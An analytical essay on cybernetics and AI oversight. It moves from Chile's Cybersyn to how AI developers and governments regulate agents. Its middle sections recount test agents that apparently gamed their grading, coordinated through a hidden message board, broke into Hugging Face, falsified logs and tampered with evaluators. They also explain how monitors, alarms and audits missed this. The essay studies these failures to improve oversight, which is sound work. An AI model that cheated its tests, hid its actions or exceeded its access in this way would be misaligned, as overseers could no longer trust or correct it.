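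This is a reasonable defence of the design, but it depends on officials waiting before they intervene. All the data went to a central computer, and nothing in the software made anyone wait. Beer's safeguards lay mainly in how people were supposed to use the machines, and Medina judges them weak. Beer warned in April 1973 that his tools could become instruments of oppression if a government adopted them without the rest of the design.

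Some of his colleagues had similar doubts. When Beer sent them the draft of a speech about the project, Espejo replied that Chile's revolution involved "the problem of power" as well as control. He warned that governments might use cybernetics for repression if it ignored power. Allende's position was ambiguous. He had asked Beer for a decentralised system, but told the French writer Régis Debray that he favoured a centralised economy in which firms would carry out the government's production plans.

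The project did little to give workers more power. The team had instructions to build its factory models with workers' committees, and Beer argued that people who had worked in a plant for years knew best how to model it. But engineers often talked down to the workers or dealt only with managers, and most workers never learned that the system existed. Mademsa, a manufacturer of electrical equipment, was one exception. Its employees used the production figures to argue for bonuses, but the factory stopped work on Cybersyn when its interventor left.

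Even so, the critics overestimated how much control the government had. Espejo and Benadof could not force state firms to take part, and they struggled to get managers to send their figures every day. The factories kept much of their independence mainly because CORFO lacked the means to take it away. A stronger government with the same equipment could have ignored Beer's time limits.

### What one unfinished case can show

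In October 1972 Beer set the project the goal of transforming industrial management and bringing Chilean industry to full capacity within a year. The coup came roughly a month before the deadline, when the goal already looked out of reach because even day-to-day regulation had become steadily harder during 1973. But many of the disturbances were beyond any production manager's control. The price of copper, Chile's main export, was falling, foreign lenders had cut off credit, and the government's opponents were trying to stop the economy. Cybersyn tracked the flow of materials and goods through factories, so its users could see some of the effects of these events but do little about the causes.

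The failure to reach full capacity is therefore weak evidence against Beer's design, but the coup and the blockade are not evidence for it either. To show that Cybersyn regulated production, researchers would need to know how often Cyberstride detected a real problem, how quickly someone solved it, and whether similar problems lasted longer in firms outside the system. Simply comparing the connected firms with the rest would be misleading. If Allende's figures were right, the connected firms averaged nearly three times the revenue of the others, so they probably differed in many other ways.

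Cybersyn showed that a fairly poor country with one available computer could collect production news from much of its state industry within days, and that officials could use the network well in an emergency it was not designed for. It did not show whether a government can run a whole state sector as a regulator, because that also requires turning the news into effective corrections, month after month, in ordinary conditions.

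Between 1986 and 1988, in calmer conditions than Chile's, Uruguay's government built an information system called URUCIB for the president's office, with Beer as an adviser. It used software similar to Cyberstride to give early warning of changes in economic data. UMBAU's *Hidden Histories of Technology and Cybernetics in Latin America* calls it perhaps the most successful implementation of Beer's ideas. But Espejo found no discussion in the project leader's account of how the viable system model might change the country's companies and institutions. URUCIB is therefore better evidence for Beer's early-warning software than for his theory of how to organise a state.

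## AI developers as regulators of their own systems

An AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, has far better early-warning software than Chile or Uruguay had. Unlike a textile mill, it also has to regulate AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little human direction. In Ashby's scheme, the essential variable can be the number of times a developer's agents act outside the limits the company has set, for instance by breaking into someone else's computers. The acceptable number is zero or close to it. OpenAI accepted such a limit when it wrote of its worst case so far that "this incident should never have occurred".

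That case happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and outside investigators have described the events in unusual detail, so most of the evidence below concerns OpenAI. That focus does not show that Anthropic or Google DeepMind regulates its systems better. The Decoder reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

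### Earlier diagnoses

*Pathways to AGI* gives the most direct diagnosis based on Beer's viable system model, suggesting that the companies behind the leading models may be "structurally non-viable in Beer's sense". It argues that they govern their products too slowly and explain them poorly, that commercial pressure keeps them from pausing, and that they fail to bring safety, deployment and long-term planning together. It does not measure any of these faults. Its claim about pausing soon came into doubt when, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models at what it called significant cost.

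*Pathways to AGI* also shows how easily Beer's labels can fit anything. It interprets chatbots' tendency to flatter users as a sign of a weak System 5, the function that holds an organisation's identity. Another analyst could blame System 3, present management, for rewarding user approval, and no observation would show which was right. The model explains a failure, rather than just renaming it, only if an analyst could have found the missing function beforehand and predicted what would go wrong or which repair would work.

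Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, came closer to this standard. They used safety engineering methods for identifying controllers, actions and feedback, as in Ashby's scheme. They based their description of a generic developer on public documents, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These frameworks set out which dangerous abilities a company will look for in its models and how it will respond.

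The search found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The public documents covered monitoring and access controls fairly well, but were much vaguer about who was in charge. They named nobody with the authority to pause or restrict the models' use inside the company, and nobody responsible for reporting incidents. They named one controller with the power to expand a model's deployment, but nobody with the power to reduce it.

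Carlucci and colleagues published this in June 2026. In August OpenAI promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run or approve its restart, which would address a problem close to one of the gaps they had found. This is a modest success for the approach, because a list of 50 gaps was likely to include something relevant to the next accident. Carlucci and colleagues also stress that a company may have people in charge whom it does not name publicly.

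### Research teams and their tests

An AI developer's System 1 consists of the product teams that serve customers and the research teams that train and test models. The Hugging Face attack began in a research test of how well models could exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without internet access.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Many had been given impossible tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 (22 per cent) of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board.

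Training had probably made this behaviour more likely. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes training runs in which agents earned rewards after getting round the limits of a task, and in one such run this behaviour became more common over time. The training loop worked like Ashby's autopilot with its ailerons connected backwards, since each correction made the error larger. Cybernetics helps to explain the failure here, because it predicts that more training of the same kind will make the problem worse until someone changes what earns a reward.

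OpenAI already had safeguards that might have prevented the attack. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. The company also had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text it produces while working through a problem, but did not run them on this test.

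*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes a system's intrinsic variety (what it can do) from its effective variety (what it will do), and applies Ashby's law to the latter. OpenAI's unused monitors added only to intrinsic variety. The distinction describes the failure well but does not explain why nobody switched the monitors on. OpenAI says it had focused its monitoring more on agents that write code for its staff than on research.

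### Coordination between people and between agents

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before the attack and to stop it sooner afterwards. The table combines OpenAI's accounts with Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of the board |
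| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the board | On-call staff let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity put a shared service out of action | The security team rebuilt the service, and testing resumed |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
| 19 July | A security tool raised another alert | Staff began stopping the test five and a half hours later |

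The response to the July outage resembles what Cyert and March called problemistic search, which starts close to the symptom. The security team repaired the failed service and closed a security hole. Their work happened to erase the message board, but the agents still had impossible tasks and the same habits. The rebuilt service was running by 6 July, and the agents had a new board by 8 July.

Poor coordination, which Beer's System 2 is meant to prevent, explains part of this. If the research team that saw the board in May had shared a record of odd behaviour with the security team, the July repair might have gone further. But the on-call staff in June knew about the board and still let the test run, so they also lacked a rule for deciding what was serious. OpenAI replies that "with the benefit of hindsight" the early signals should have led to an earlier response. Hindsight is a fair defence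 for a slow response to one stray message, but a weaker one when agents were already reaching the internet without permission.

Developers increasingly use teams of agents for their own work, which creates a second coordination problem. In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srinivasan and colleagues investigated why such teams can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less and ignored or deflected problems more often. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. Letting agents talk in group chats or criticise one another's work did not reliably help.

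This finding suggests that agents need someone responsible for the problem as well as a way to discuss it. That is more useful than a diagnosis of "weak System 2", which would have justified the group chat as readily as the safety lead. The staff who saw OpenAI's warnings may have needed the same, though a study of agents cannot establish that about people.

Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, proposes dividing work among AI agents so that they check one another. One agent writes a document, a second checks it against the sources, and a third judges the argument without seeing the sources. Over 474 tasks, the second agent found fabrication in 52 per cent of the drafts submitted. But Waites did not compare the system with a single agent, and all the agents used the same family of models, so they may have missed some of the same errors.

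Good coordination also does not guarantee a good result. The agents that attacked Hugging Face assigned one another work, asked others to wait and sometimes vetoed a plan. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90 per cent of them joined in. Their network illustrates Ulrich's complaint that a smuggling ring could be well organised by Beer's standards.

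### Commercial pressure and the forecasting of risk

Beer expected System 3, which manages the present, to usually override System 4, which considers the future, unless the two were evenly matched. There is some evidence of this at OpenAI. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that employees warned management months before the attack that the company was not monitoring new models well enough during testing. Management reportedly told them that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule.

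If this is right, the people in charge had the information and chose speed. Beer's model describes the imbalance, but competition between developers explains it better. Any theory in which companies respond to incentives would predict the same choice.

After the attack, OpenAI put safety ahead of speed by delaying its next model, Astra. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, was still on hold in late August. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company might "have to pace the rate of AI development". This fits Cyert and March's account, in which managers turn to a neglected goal once results fall below an acceptable level. It does not show that OpenAI will prioritise safety again when another release is due.

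More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow the automated development of AI. Many may have doubted that one company could hold back alone for long.

Beer's model does not account for a further weakness in System 4, which is that an attempt to measure a danger can create it. At OpenAI, a group of safety leaders called the Safety Advisory Group assesses what new models can do, judges whether the safeguards are adequate and advises management. It bases these judgements on tests like the one in July, which created the danger it was meant to measure. The company had prepared its strongest safeguards for models that customers would use, but the harm came from an internal model that it never meant to release.

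There had been warnings of this. In a letter to OpenAI, US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) quotes an employee who told *Time* that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. It was therefore possible to forecast such incidents, at least in outline, but the forecasts had too little influence on how OpenAI ran its tests.

### Detection and audit

On 17 June 2026, agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website, including a crude hacking attempt that failed. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, think the agents were answering a question about school statistics from a published test of web research. The researchers found similar activity on many other government sites, but could not confidently attribute all of it to OpenAI. They found no case in which agents obtained non-public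 information.

The public heard of this 100 days later. OpenAI then disclosed that its agents had also used websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and data from the Census Bureau in unexpected ways. *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites* (Elliott and Huo, 2026) reports that this happened without the company's knowledge. According to NPR's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026), researchers at the AI laboratory Transluce had found details on the open web and alerted OpenAI to them. OpenAI said that most of the activity it had reviewed was routine research on public pages, and that it had found no changes to the commission's data or use of the commission's accounts. The Department of Education found no effect on its website or databases.

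In Beer's model, System 3* checks operations directly instead of waiting for reports. Checking one request in 10,000 would have turned up about twenty of those sent to the Department of Education. Each might have looked harmless on its own, but twenty requests to one small government site could have prompted someone to ask why.

The model predicts that a company without such checks will often learn of its failures from outsiders, and this partly happened. However, poor detection and late disclosure are different faults. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI kept quiet for weeks about agents that had used the wiki as a message board, and confirmed the incident only after Reuters published the story. *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (Reuters, 2026) cites six independent investigations that found more than ten other websites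 used in a similar way. Neither case shows by itself that OpenAI failed to notice. Failures that a company finds and fixes privately also seldom make the news, so news coverage may overstate how much detection depends on outsiders.

METR's August investigation was an audit after the event. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and received over a thousand full transcripts, far more access than outsiders usually get. But OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and the seven questions it agreed with them did not cover whether its safeguards had worked. METR also has to be invited, whereas a manager in Beer's hospital group can send auditors to a ward that does not want them. METR admits it was aware, while drafting, that its report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators, although it stands by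 its conclusions.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes existing checks as "largely confined to narrow technical domains" and considers a wider audit that would examine the company as well as its models. Such an auditor could ask which tests the monitors do not cover. Asking this in June could have exposed the gap in coverage that mattered in July.

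### Alarms and the people who raise them

Both security alerts at OpenAI, in June and on 19 July, reached people who could act. Unlike an ordinary alert, Beer's algedonic signal has a time limit, after which the problem moves to someone more senior. OpenAI has since adopted a similar limit. When its monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, the staff on call have 30 minutes to show that it is false, and if they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

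On 19 July the alert came at 12:03, but staff did not begin stopping the test until 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring. Had the 30-minute rule applied, staff would have had to pause the test by 12:33, about two hours before the agents read the secrets. Delay explains much of the damage that day, and cybernetic theory correctly suggests shortening it.

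The rule depends on how often the monitors are wrong. If OpenAI ran 20,000 agents a day and one in 10,000 wrongly set off a severe alert, staff would face two false alarms a day and might start to dismiss real ones. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. But the company had drawn on its knowledge of the attack to improve the monitors it used to review past runs, so the test may overstate how well they work, and a different kind of misbehaviour could be harder to catch.

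Employees can also raise alarms, as some reportedly did about monitoring at OpenAI before the attack. Their warning reached management, but it would have no effect unless management chose to act.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes a channel that would depend less on managers' goodwill. Any member of staff worried about an imminent and extreme risk could trigger a short halt without first persuading senior management. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. The design is untested, and frequent halts might be expensive, but it would give the person who sees the problem a way to respond.

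### The board or trust that holds the mission

The three developers assign System 5 to different bodies. A non-profit foundation oversees OpenAI, and its board's Safety and Security Committee supervises the company's safety practices. Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, and gave it the power to choose some of the directors. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose directors answer to its shareholders, so no separate body is responsible for Google DeepMind's mission.

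The clearest public test came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within days Altman was reinstated and most of the directors who had opposed him were gone. The board had full legal authority but could not use it without losing the company. In Ashby's terms, it had fewer usable responses than its legal powers suggested. This helps to explain the outcome, which someone might have predicted by asking beforehand what the board could do if the staff resisted.

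In 2026 the committee oversaw the review of the Hugging Face attack, as OpenAI (2026) announced that July. This is weaker evidence of an independent System 5, because managers also had strong reasons to want a review. A harder test would be whether the committee would stop a profitable release that managers wanted. The same test would suit Anthropic's trust, and could show whether Google DeepMind's safety framework can delay a product without a separate body to defend the framework.

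### When the regulator depends on the AI it regulates

Developers now use AI models to monitor other models and to search for security flaws. In Ashby's scheme, the regulator is not built from parts of the system it regulates, but an AI monitor and the agents it checks may be closely related models.

The agents in the July test also tried to mislead the software they thought would grade them. According to OpenAI's technical report, they sometimes tried to hide their cheating by erasing or altering their message logs, or by inserting malicious code into the evaluator's software. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers.

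Cybernetics shows why this is dangerous, because a regulator cannot correct errors that are missing from its records. It does not explain why the agents tried it. A better explanation is probably that training had rewarded cheating.

Outside auditors face a related problem. METR had too many transcripts to read, so it delegated much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents", using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, all on a small scale, and that its automated search had missed some cases. But OpenAI's technical report states that no attempt OpenAI observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. METR did not see that report before publication, and the two accounts need to be reconciled because an audit depends on accurate records.

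Adding more AI monitors helps only if they fail in different ways. Two monitors that each miss 10 per cent of bad actions will together miss 1 per cent if their failures are independent, but still 10 per cent if they miss the same ones. OpenAI's technical report recommends several independent controls for computer security, and the same reasoning applies to AI monitors, which may fail together if they are built from closely related models.

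## Governments as regulators of AI developers

If a developer's monitors can all fail together, someone outside the company needs to be able to notice and act. Governments are the obvious candidates. But a government regulates AI developers in Ashby's sense only if its actions depend on what the developers' systems do and keep some kind of harm within limits.

*The Government of Risk* (Hood, Rothstein and Baldwin, 2001) divides any system for regulating risk into three components: information gathering, standard setting and behaviour modification (as listed in Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review*, 2019). On a road, cameras gather information, the speed limit is the standard, and fines change how people drive. The three components correspond to a cybernetic regulator's sensors, goal and effectors. The magazine *Risk&Regulation* (2006) describes such regimes as control systems which,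 like any other, have to deal with failure.

The components must also connect. According to *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026), a legal requirement works as an essential variable only if someone can measure it, a channel carries the measurement, a rule turns it into a decision, and the decision leads to an intervention. The main arrangements for AI developers meet these conditions to very different degrees:

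| | EU AI Act | California's frontier AI law | White House commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Documents, incident reports and, on demand, access to models | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use | Internal and external audits, which go to a committee of each company's board |
| Standard | Assess and reduce "systemic risks" | Follow the company's own published framework | Keep models from entering computer systems in unintended ways, and monitor several other risks |
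| Means of changing behaviour | Fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, orders to restrict or withdraw a model | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No penalties |
| Status | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Voluntary, signed on 29 September 2026 |

### What authorities can see

The EU's AI Act gives authorities the broadest access to information about AI developers. Developers of general-purpose models on the European market must document them. If training a model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risks, and its developer must also test it, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers and conduct its own evaluations of their models. A voluntary code of practice,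 which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets deadlines of two to fifteen days for a first incident report, depending on the harm.

Under California's law, large developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks they have found in using their models internally, normally every three months. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require incident reports within 72 hours.

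Under the White House commitments, most information stays inside the companies. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that each company promised to work with an independent external auditor and to set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. President Trump suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", but they could do so only if the companies showed them those reports. The White House has also drafted a framework for vetting models before release. Forlini (2026) reported in August that taking part was voluntary and that the White House did not plan to publish the details.

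All three arrangements depend heavily on what companies choose to look for and report. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes present oversight as mainly retrospective and based on the regulated firm's own information and analysis. It warns that such oversight can become a formality. England's star ratings for hospitals had the same weakness, because the government relied on figures from the hospitals it was judging.

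Governments see least inside the companies, where the attack on Hugging Face began. The EU Act exempts research and testing that takes place before a model goes on the market, so it is unclear how much of OpenAI's July test the Act covered. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains why this gap is hard to close. A rule could apply to any model that does a certain kind of work inside a company. This would target the relevant models but rely on self-reports that authorities cannot easily verify. A fixed threshold, such as the amount of computing used in training, is easier to check but may cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

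### What counts as failure

None of these arrangements sets a numerical limit like the Bank of England's inflation target. The EU Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not specify how much risk is acceptable. Under the code of practice, each developer is expected to define and justify the level it considers acceptable.

California's law mostly requires each developer to follow the framework it publishes, so a developer with a vague framework has less to comply with. The law itself defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. But developers must report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury.

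The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would not qualify under that heading. Another covers models that deceive their developer to subvert its controls in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. Some of the July agents tried to hide their cheating, so lawyers could argue that this heading does or does not apply. Reporting rules should make clear whether cases like this must be reported, because a near miss is often the best warning of something worse.

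The White House commitments come closest to naming the right variable. According to *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026), a report on Chinese state radio's website 央广网, companies must monitor cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical risks and prevent models from intruding into technical systems in unintended ways. These intrusions are countable, and the implied limit is zero. The commitments therefore have the most measurable standard of these arrangements, but also the weakest means of enforcement.

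### Fines, recalls and a lawsuit

The European Commission has the strongest powers. It can order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and it can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be 0.002 per cent of the same turnover, so the fine alone would hardly affect such a company's decisions, although bad publicity and the threat of further lawsuits might.

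Trump called the White House commitments "morally binding". 央广网 notes that they list no enforcement measures or penalties, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, concludes that the United States will stick to self-regulation for the largest developers. According to the text of the commitments, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. As Associated Press points out, the companies had already taken or promised some of these steps, so even full compliance might change little. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the agency that recent hacking incidents were a reason to put less faith in self-policing.

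California also sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The suit came four months after Hugging Face announced the break-in, too late to limit the damage.

Liability may still influence the next decision about safeguards. Ashby's law helps to explain one advantage it has over a rule book. A rule book needs a separate entry for each kind of misconduct, but a court can apply one question, whether the company took reasonable care, to harms that nobody listed in advance. However, liability works only if someone notices the harm, traces it to a company and shows that better precautions would have prevented it. It is also little use against a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

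*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* lists responses between a small fine and a recall. A government could bar a company from releasing models until it fixes its internal safeguards, or make executives personally liable if they knowingly misrepresent what their internal models can do. A release ban would have suited OpenAI's situation in July, since the fault was in how the company ran its tests. Personal liability would address the dependence on self-reports, because executives who could lose their own money have a reason to check what the company tells the government.

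### Eight months for the models, five years for the law

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, show how quickly the disturbances can change. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the institute's small, weakly defended test network. On 1 December the institute reported that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest network in every completed run (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, 2026). The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

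The conditions favoured the models because their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given them extra access at the start. The result therefore does not show how often they would break into a well-defended company. But an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded, so models improved greatly within eight months.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could first enforce its rules on general-purpose models in August 2026. That is just over five years, about eight times the gap between the two test results. California's law took effect about a year after the bill was introduced, but a company that reported to the state every three months would still have sent at most three summaries between April and December.

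In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo, Müller and Snell treat speed as part of requisite variety. A heating system that measures the temperature once a year cannot keep a room comfortable, however powerful it is. They give the lag between technology and law as an example of the same lack of variety.

A government does not need a new law for each new model, so comparing the pace of model releases with the pace of legislation can mislead. A central bank can change its interest rate within weeks because parliament set the goal and delegated the response. The EU has a limited form of this arrangement. The Commission can change the computing threshold without a new Act, whereas California's technology department can only recommend changes to the legislature.

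A law can also specify what will trigger a new assessment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* suggests triggers based on a model's abilities, its uses or a pattern of incidents, in addition to fixed reviews. For example, a first success on the institute's small network could have triggered a review of every developer's controls in April, before the next quarterly report. Someone would still have to run the tests often enough and keep making harder ones. The institute's hardest network has been beaten in every completed run, so the institute needs a harder one to measure further progress.

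### Whether outsiders have enough responses

A stronger objection to outside oversight is that no agency could keep up even with fast procedures, because AI systems can do too many different things. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, make this argument about companies that use AI agents. They conclude from Ashby's law that unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially", because the variety of agents' behaviour grows quickly while a person's capacity does not. If every pair of agents can interact, 100 agents have 4,950 possible pairs and 1,000 agents have 499,500. They express the condition for adequate oversight as:

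human variety × G ≥ agents' variety

G is the gain from tools such as automatic triage, summaries and AI supervisors. Suppose a team can judge 200 actions a day and its agents take 100,000. G must then be at least 500. Software could achieve this by approving 99.8 per cent of the actions and passing the other 200 to the team. The condition must hold at the busiest moment, because a team that copes on an average day may still miss an attack that produces a flood of alerts.

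Telukunta and colleagues also state the requirement in terms of entropy:

H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O)

A is the agents' behaviour and O is the oversight. The right-hand side of the inequality is the information that O carries about A, which can never exceed H(O). The inequality therefore holds for every overseer, even one who approves actions by tossing a coin, so it cannot distinguish good oversight from bad. The condition with G could fail, but testing it requires a way to measure variety. Counting actions is a poor measure, because a hundred thousand identical refunds need only one rule.

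Their evidence comes from 62 documented failures of AI agents. Weak human oversight contributed to 69 per cent of these failures but was coded as the primary fault in only two, partly because the study assigned each failure to the first layer of control that could have stopped it. These figures suggest that oversight is often weak when agents fail. They do not show that a shortage of variety was the reason, since the study did not measure variety or examine a comparable set of agents that worked safely.

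*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* uses Ashby's law to argue that periodic audits are inadequate as the only form of oversight, because each audit acts once while the agents keep producing new behaviour. The paper describes this as an application of the law, not a proof.

If a fault starts on a random day and lasts 30 days, a one-day annual audit has about an 8 per cent chance of falling while the fault is active. However, an auditor can also examine the controls themselves and may find a gap, such as OpenAI's unmonitored test, before any agent exploits it.

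Ashby's law also leaves governments several ways to cope with the variety of AI systems, one of which is to regulate only a few outcomes. If a government's goal is to keep agents from breaking into other people's computers, it doesn't need a different response to every sentence a model writes. A single response, such as suspending the model, could stop break-ins that have thousands of different causes. This works only if the authority learns of a break-in early and the suspension takes effect in time. Suspension is also crude, so officials may hesitate to use it against a model that hospitals and banks depend on.

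A government can also restrict the source of the disturbances. It might forbid tests of hacking ability on computers connected to the internet, or require approval before a company runs more than a certain number of agents together. This reduces the variety that anyone has to match, as a fixed menu reduces the variety of orders a kitchen has to handle. But such restrictions also rule out some useful work. Restrictions on use are much weaker once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because nobody can recall all the copies.

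Finally, a government can require companies to regulate themselves and check whether they do. Officials would check that each developer's monitors, alarms and audits work instead of following every agent, much as Ashby's men maintain air-conditioners instead of adjusting the temperature of every room. California's law and the White House commitments both rely on this approach. Unlike an air-conditioner, however, a developer may have a reason to report falsely, because it may gain a great deal from an early release. Such delegation therefore needs independent audits and consequences for failing them, and the White House commitments include only the audits.

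Even honest companies can miss a danger that is visible only across the industry. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* notes that financial firms increasingly share the same models and cloud platforms, so a change to one model or platform can affect many firms before any single firm sees a pattern. An agency that collected reports from all of them could see the pattern sooner. The variety argument is therefore sound against an inspector who tries to approve every action, but weak against outside oversight in general.

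### Losing control without a takeover

Chin, Chiodo, Müller and Snell are less concerned with whether people can control AI than with whether they can still get what they want. They define control as the ability to set plausible goals that would not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, on this definition, because it needs no action. Control requires:

- setting goals and changing them when they fail
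- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening
- enough variety to deal with disturbances, including the ability to respond in time
- parts whose goals are compatible enough with those of the whole.

A group can lose control if any of these fails, even when no AI system takes control from it. Courts, for example, face a growing problem because fake evidence takes little effort to generate with AI but a lot to check. A court that spent all its time on forgeries would fail at its purpose.

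The payments company Klarna lost variety when it used an AI assistant for customer service. It reported that the assistant did the work of 700 agents, and it slowed its hiring. It handled routine queries faster but unusual cases less well, and its chief executive later conceded that the company had cut costs too far. Chin and colleagues recommend giving AI systems more responsibility in small, reversible steps and keeping a way to do the work without them. Government departments that automate their own inspections would need the same precautions.

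A human approval step may not be enough, because the people who might recognise a problem may never consider it. In May 2026 Starbucks Korea advertised a "tank" tumbler on the anniversary of the 1980 massacre in Gwangju, with a slogan that an AI tool had reportedly produced. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, but some signed without opening the attachments, nobody raised the date, and someone reportedly added the slogan later without sending it for approval.

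The framework is harder to apply to humanity as a whole because, as Chin and colleagues acknowledge, humanity has no central authority or explicit goals. Their best example of a worldwide control loop is the recovery of the ozone layer. Scientists detected the thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the ban worked. That problem had a measurable variable and an identified cause. AI has neither on the same scale, so the example is more useful for showing what is missing than as evidence that humanity will cope.

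They also worry about lost diversity. In late 2025, three companies held an estimated 88 per cent of the market for language models that businesses connect to their software. If thousands of organisations make decisions with a few similar models, their mistakes may coincide, whereas independent human mistakes would have partly cancelled out. Chin and colleagues suggest borrowing from banking rules, which require the largest banks to hold more capital as they become more important to the financial system. The top category in those rules is deliberately empty, to deter any bank from growing into it.

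The framework is more useful for finding weaknesses than for estimating risk. The researchers selected its examples as illustrations, so the examples do not show how often AI reduces or increases control. Its definition of loss of control is also broad enough to include missing a train. However, the framework gives governments a sensible target, which is to try to ensure that people can recover from failures, since governments cannot prevent all of them.

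### If states and firms no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a loss of control that might be irreversible. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems take over these roles, firms and states will have less reason to respond when people object. This could happen through a series of individually sensible decisions, without any AI system rebelling.

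When a government is viewed as a regulator, public dissatisfaction is its error signal, and leaders act on that signal in large part because they depend on people. If a state raises 80 per cent of its revenue from workers, and a tenth of them stop working and pay no tax, it loses 8 per cent of its revenue. If AI companies come to pay 80 per cent of the taxes and workers only 20 per cent, the same protest costs the state 2 per cent. The government can still see that people are dissatisfied, but it has less reason to respond.

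Kulveit and colleagues think the three systems influence one another, so voting may not solve this problem even though ballots count equally whoever pays the taxes. Companies that grow rich from AI could spend more on lobbying, and AI systems could shape what voters read and want. Chin and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment with roughly 5,000 users of the social network X. Switching on X's algorithmic feed made users' political attitudes more conservative, and the shift persisted after they went back to a chronological feed. The experiment shows that a ranking system can influence voters, though not that it can make elections ineffective.

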